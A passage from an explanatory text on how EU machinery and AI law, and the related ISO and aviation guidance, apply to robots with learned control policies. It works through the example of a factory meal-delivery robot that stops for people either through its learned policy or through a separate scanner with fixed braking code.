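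The regulation covers most machines with powered moving parts. It excludes cars and aircraft, which have their own laws, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The pavement robot is a borderline case. According to its preamble, the regulation covers road transport that has no EU law of its own, except for risks that arise from travelling on public roads. If a pavement counts as part of the road, national traffic law may govern a collision there, while the regulation covers the robot's battery and emergency stop. This section therefore uses the example of a robot that carries meals between buildings on a factory's private site.

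### Risk assessment as a design duty

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, then design and build the machine based on the results. The manufacturer sets the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and reduces the risks in the usual order, starting with design. A "hazard" here is any potential source of injury, which is broader than its meaning in STPA, where it is a system state. If the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve after sale, the assessment must include the hazards the manufacturer can foresee from those changes. The preamble extends this to software updates that the manufacturer already expects.

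The regulation also has requirements for machines that travel without a driver, and several of them affect the hardware:

- The robot must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.
- It must be able to brake safely at every load, speed, surface and slope that the manufacturer allows.
- Where a remote supervisor is relevant, the robot must be unable to operate while the supervision system is inactive.
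- The supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only when able to see where it is going, directly or by camera.

The robot must also keep performing its safety functions while it follows a supervisor's commands, so a supervisor couldn't switch off the automatic brake to catch up on late deliveries.

None of these duties has to be completed before training. The manufacturer must have the complete file ready before selling the robot or first using it for its intended purpose.

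### When a learned policy needs an outside assessor

The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk that the measure is meant to reduce. Stopping for a person meets this definition, but finding the shortest route to the canteen does not.

If a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body can examine the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine individually. It has to assess only the learned safety system. For most other machines, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself.

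It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a frozen policy, meaning one that stopped learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a certification company, notes that the regulation has no explicit technical definition of the term. The preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen policy can no longer learn, which suggests that it is exempt, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. The preamble also justifies outside assessment by citing opacity and dependence on data, and a neural network remains just as opaque and dependent on data after it is frozen.

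Intertek favours a reading based on what the system is capable of, not only on when it learns. This reading isn't official, and Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad interpretation. Still, a team that plans to give a frozen policy a safety function should ask a notified body about it before fixing the budget and schedule.

The rules allow a policy to keep learning after sale, provided the machine stays within its defined task and area of movement and people can correct it at any time. Even during a learning phase, the machine must not change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation. The factory robot could therefore learn quicker routes between buildings, but it couldn't try passing closer to people than the risk assessment allows.

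### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as managing training data, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product needs assessment by a third party. Robot makers would originally have had to follow both laws from August 2027.

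On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved machinery to a list of sectors in which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a commentary by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

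The change could leave a gap of about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, in which a learned safety function may need outside assessment but the detailed AI requirements don't yet apply. A team that fixes its hardware in 2027 and starts selling in late 2028 may have to meet requirements that hadn't been published when it chose the parts. It can prepare for most of them, because the Commission has to reflect in them specific articles of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data, logs, human oversight, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

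The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety, whatever its purpose. A driving policy could meet this definition even if its makers intended it only to deliver meals. The second condition still depends on whether machinery law requires third-party assessment, which in turn depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". How that undefined term is interpreted may therefore determine both who assesses the robot and whether the AI requirements apply to it.

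### Two ways to stop for a person

Suppose the manufacturer is considering two versions of the factory robot. In the first, the policy recognises people and brakes for them. In the second, the same policy drives the robot, but a laser scanner and a few lines of fixed code apply the brakes whenever the clear distance ahead is shorter than the stopping distance.

| | The policy brakes for people | A scanner and fixed code brake for people |
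|---|---|---|
| What performs the safety function | The neural network, with its sensors and the brakes | The scanner, the code and the brakes |
| Outside assessment | Required if the policy keeps learning; disputed if it is frozen | Not required because of the policy |
| Main evidence | The network's behaviour across the whole operating domain | The scanner's range, the delay and the braking rate |
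| Effect of retraining | The evidence for the safety function has to be renewed | The evidence remains valid if weight, top speed and brakes stay the same |

A company that sells a scanner for detecting people can assess its compliance itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, which is an independent assessor. Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the EU has published, and products that follow them are legally presumed to comply. A robot manufacturer that buys an approved scanner can rely on that assessment, but it must still show that the scanner suits the robot's speed and brakes.

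The reliability that engineers expect of safety functions is another reason to separate the two jobs. Designers of industrial machines often aim for performance level d in the standard ISO 13849-1, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A team that could only test its policy from the outside would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show this, by the rule used earlier for rare accidents. A fleet of 500 robots working ten hours a day would take 600 days, and the count would start again after retraining. Engineers can calculate the scanner's rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of its parts and how well it detects its own faults. The comparison is rough because the standard's figure mainly describes equipment that breaks, whereas a policy makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up.

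A separate safety function covers only the hazards it can detect. If the scanner points straight ahead at shin height, it won't detect the edge of a loading dock. The policy would then be the only protection against driving off the edge, so it would perform a safety function for that hazard even though it performs none for pedestrians. The manufacturer has to check, for each hazard, whether the policy is the only protection. For the dock edge, the manufacturer could install a barrier, add a sensor that points downwards, or accept that part of the policy needs the stricter assessment.

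The second version may also be slower. By the earlier calculation, a robot with one metre of sensing can travel at no more than 0.85 metres per second if people might walk towards it. A policy that could tell who was about to step in front of the robot might safely allow a higher average speed, but its makers would have to prove that the higher speed was safe.

### The robot's documents

The Machinery Regulation lists what the technical file must contain but does not specify when to write each part. The table sorts the documents by when the team needs them.

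| Point | Documents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Intended use and foreseeable misuse; risk assessment; limits of each safety function; plans for data, simulation and testing; expected updates | No separate deadline, but the design has to take the risk assessment into account |
| Before sale or first use | Complete technical file with drawings, calculations and test results; notified body's approval where needed; instructions that describe the travel area and danger zones; declaration of conformity | Compulsory; the manufacturer keeps the file for at least ten years |
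| After an update | Record of the new safety software version; revised risk assessment and test results; new conformity assessment if the modification is substantial | The version log must cover five years after each upload |

Because sensor data controls the robot's braking, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the team developed, tested and validated it. This would include the simulator and training conditions for the robot's first version, so a team that hadn't recorded them would have to reconstruct them.

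National authorities can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as something "understandable to humans". An inspector could read the second robot's braking rule in a few minutes, but could not tell from the first robot's code why it brakes.

An update to a machine counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. These are either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. An unplanned update would qualify if it made the robot corner so fast that it needed a wider wheelbase to stay upright. On a literal reading, an update that made the robot pass closer to people might not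 qualify if the manufacturer could fix the problem by retraining, even though such an update could hurt more people.

Other duties partly fill this gap. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robots no longer comply must correct, withdraw or recall them, and each new robot must comply when running the software it is sold with. If the factory itself retrains the policy and the change is substantial, the factory takes on a manufacturer's legal duties.

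### What the technical standards cover

The law leaves most technical detail to standards, but those for learned controllers are incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers in May to base risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear. It said they should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers programmable arms and the workplaces built around them. It would not cover a wheeled robot that delivers meals, and it excludes service robots that the public can approach. Its requirements for functions such as stopping and limiting speed apply to a robot arm however its motion commands are produced, including by a learned controller. A learned policy that no longer changes could therefore plan the arm's movements while conventional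 safety functions limit them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, deals more directly with the choice between the two robots. It classifies AI by its role, including whether it is part of a safety function, can affect one indirectly, or is separated well enough not to affect one. The first robot's policy is part of a safety function, while the second's can probably affect one indirectly, because reckless driving would make the scanner intervene more often. The report also distinguishes between AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to add requirements and was still in preparation in 2025.

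The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2) covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from data collected in advance, and leaves RL to later work. It assumes that the model does not change during operation. An applicant with an RL flight controller could use the paper's advice on data and testing, but would have to agree the rest with the agency. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

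| Text | Status | RL | Learning after deployment | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Covered as machine learning | Allowed within fixed safety limits | Covered; need for outside assessment disputed |
| AI Act's high-risk requirements | To reach machinery by 2 August 2028 | Covered | Covered | Covered if the system is high-risk |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Voluntary standard | No separate method | No separate method | Usable alongside conventional safety functions |
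| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Can be classified by its role | Difficult to assess with existing methods | Main use |
| Aviation concept paper | Guidance | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for supervised and unsupervised learning |

### Whether the rules bring safety work forward

Supporters of such rules can cite the Machinery Regulation, which makes the risk assessment an input to the design. The rules also give manufacturers a financial reason to decide early what will stop the robot, because that decision determines which scanner and brakes it needs and possibly whether an outside assessor must be involved. The regulation doesn't apply until 2027, so nobody can yet compare accidents or design decisions before and after it.

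The rules may also produce paperwork that has little effect on the machine. The file only has to be ready before the machine is sold, and a manufacturer that assesses its own robot shows the file to an authority only on request. An inspector who saw only the completed file might not notice that a requirement had been written to fit a known result, as may have happened in Sivakumar's safety case.

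Official documents provide evidence that compliance can be a burden. The Omnibus preamble attributes AI Act compliance costs that were "heavier than expected" to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities, and the Machinery Regulation's preamble estimates that 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized. However, the Omnibus criticizes duties that arrived before the standards and assessors needed to meet them, and doesn't suggest that the safety work is useless.

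Critics also worry that the rules exclude learned control, and the aviation concept paper, which leaves out RL, gives them some support. Machinery law is less restrictive and lets a learned policy drive the factory robot as long as something else protects people. This works for a robot that becomes safe when it stops, but not for Lorentz and colleagues' balancing loader, which relies on a learned policy to land gently. In a commercial version, that policy could itself be the protective measure. The manufacturer would have to prove that the policy is reliable enough, find a conventional way to lower the machine, or keep everyone out of reach.
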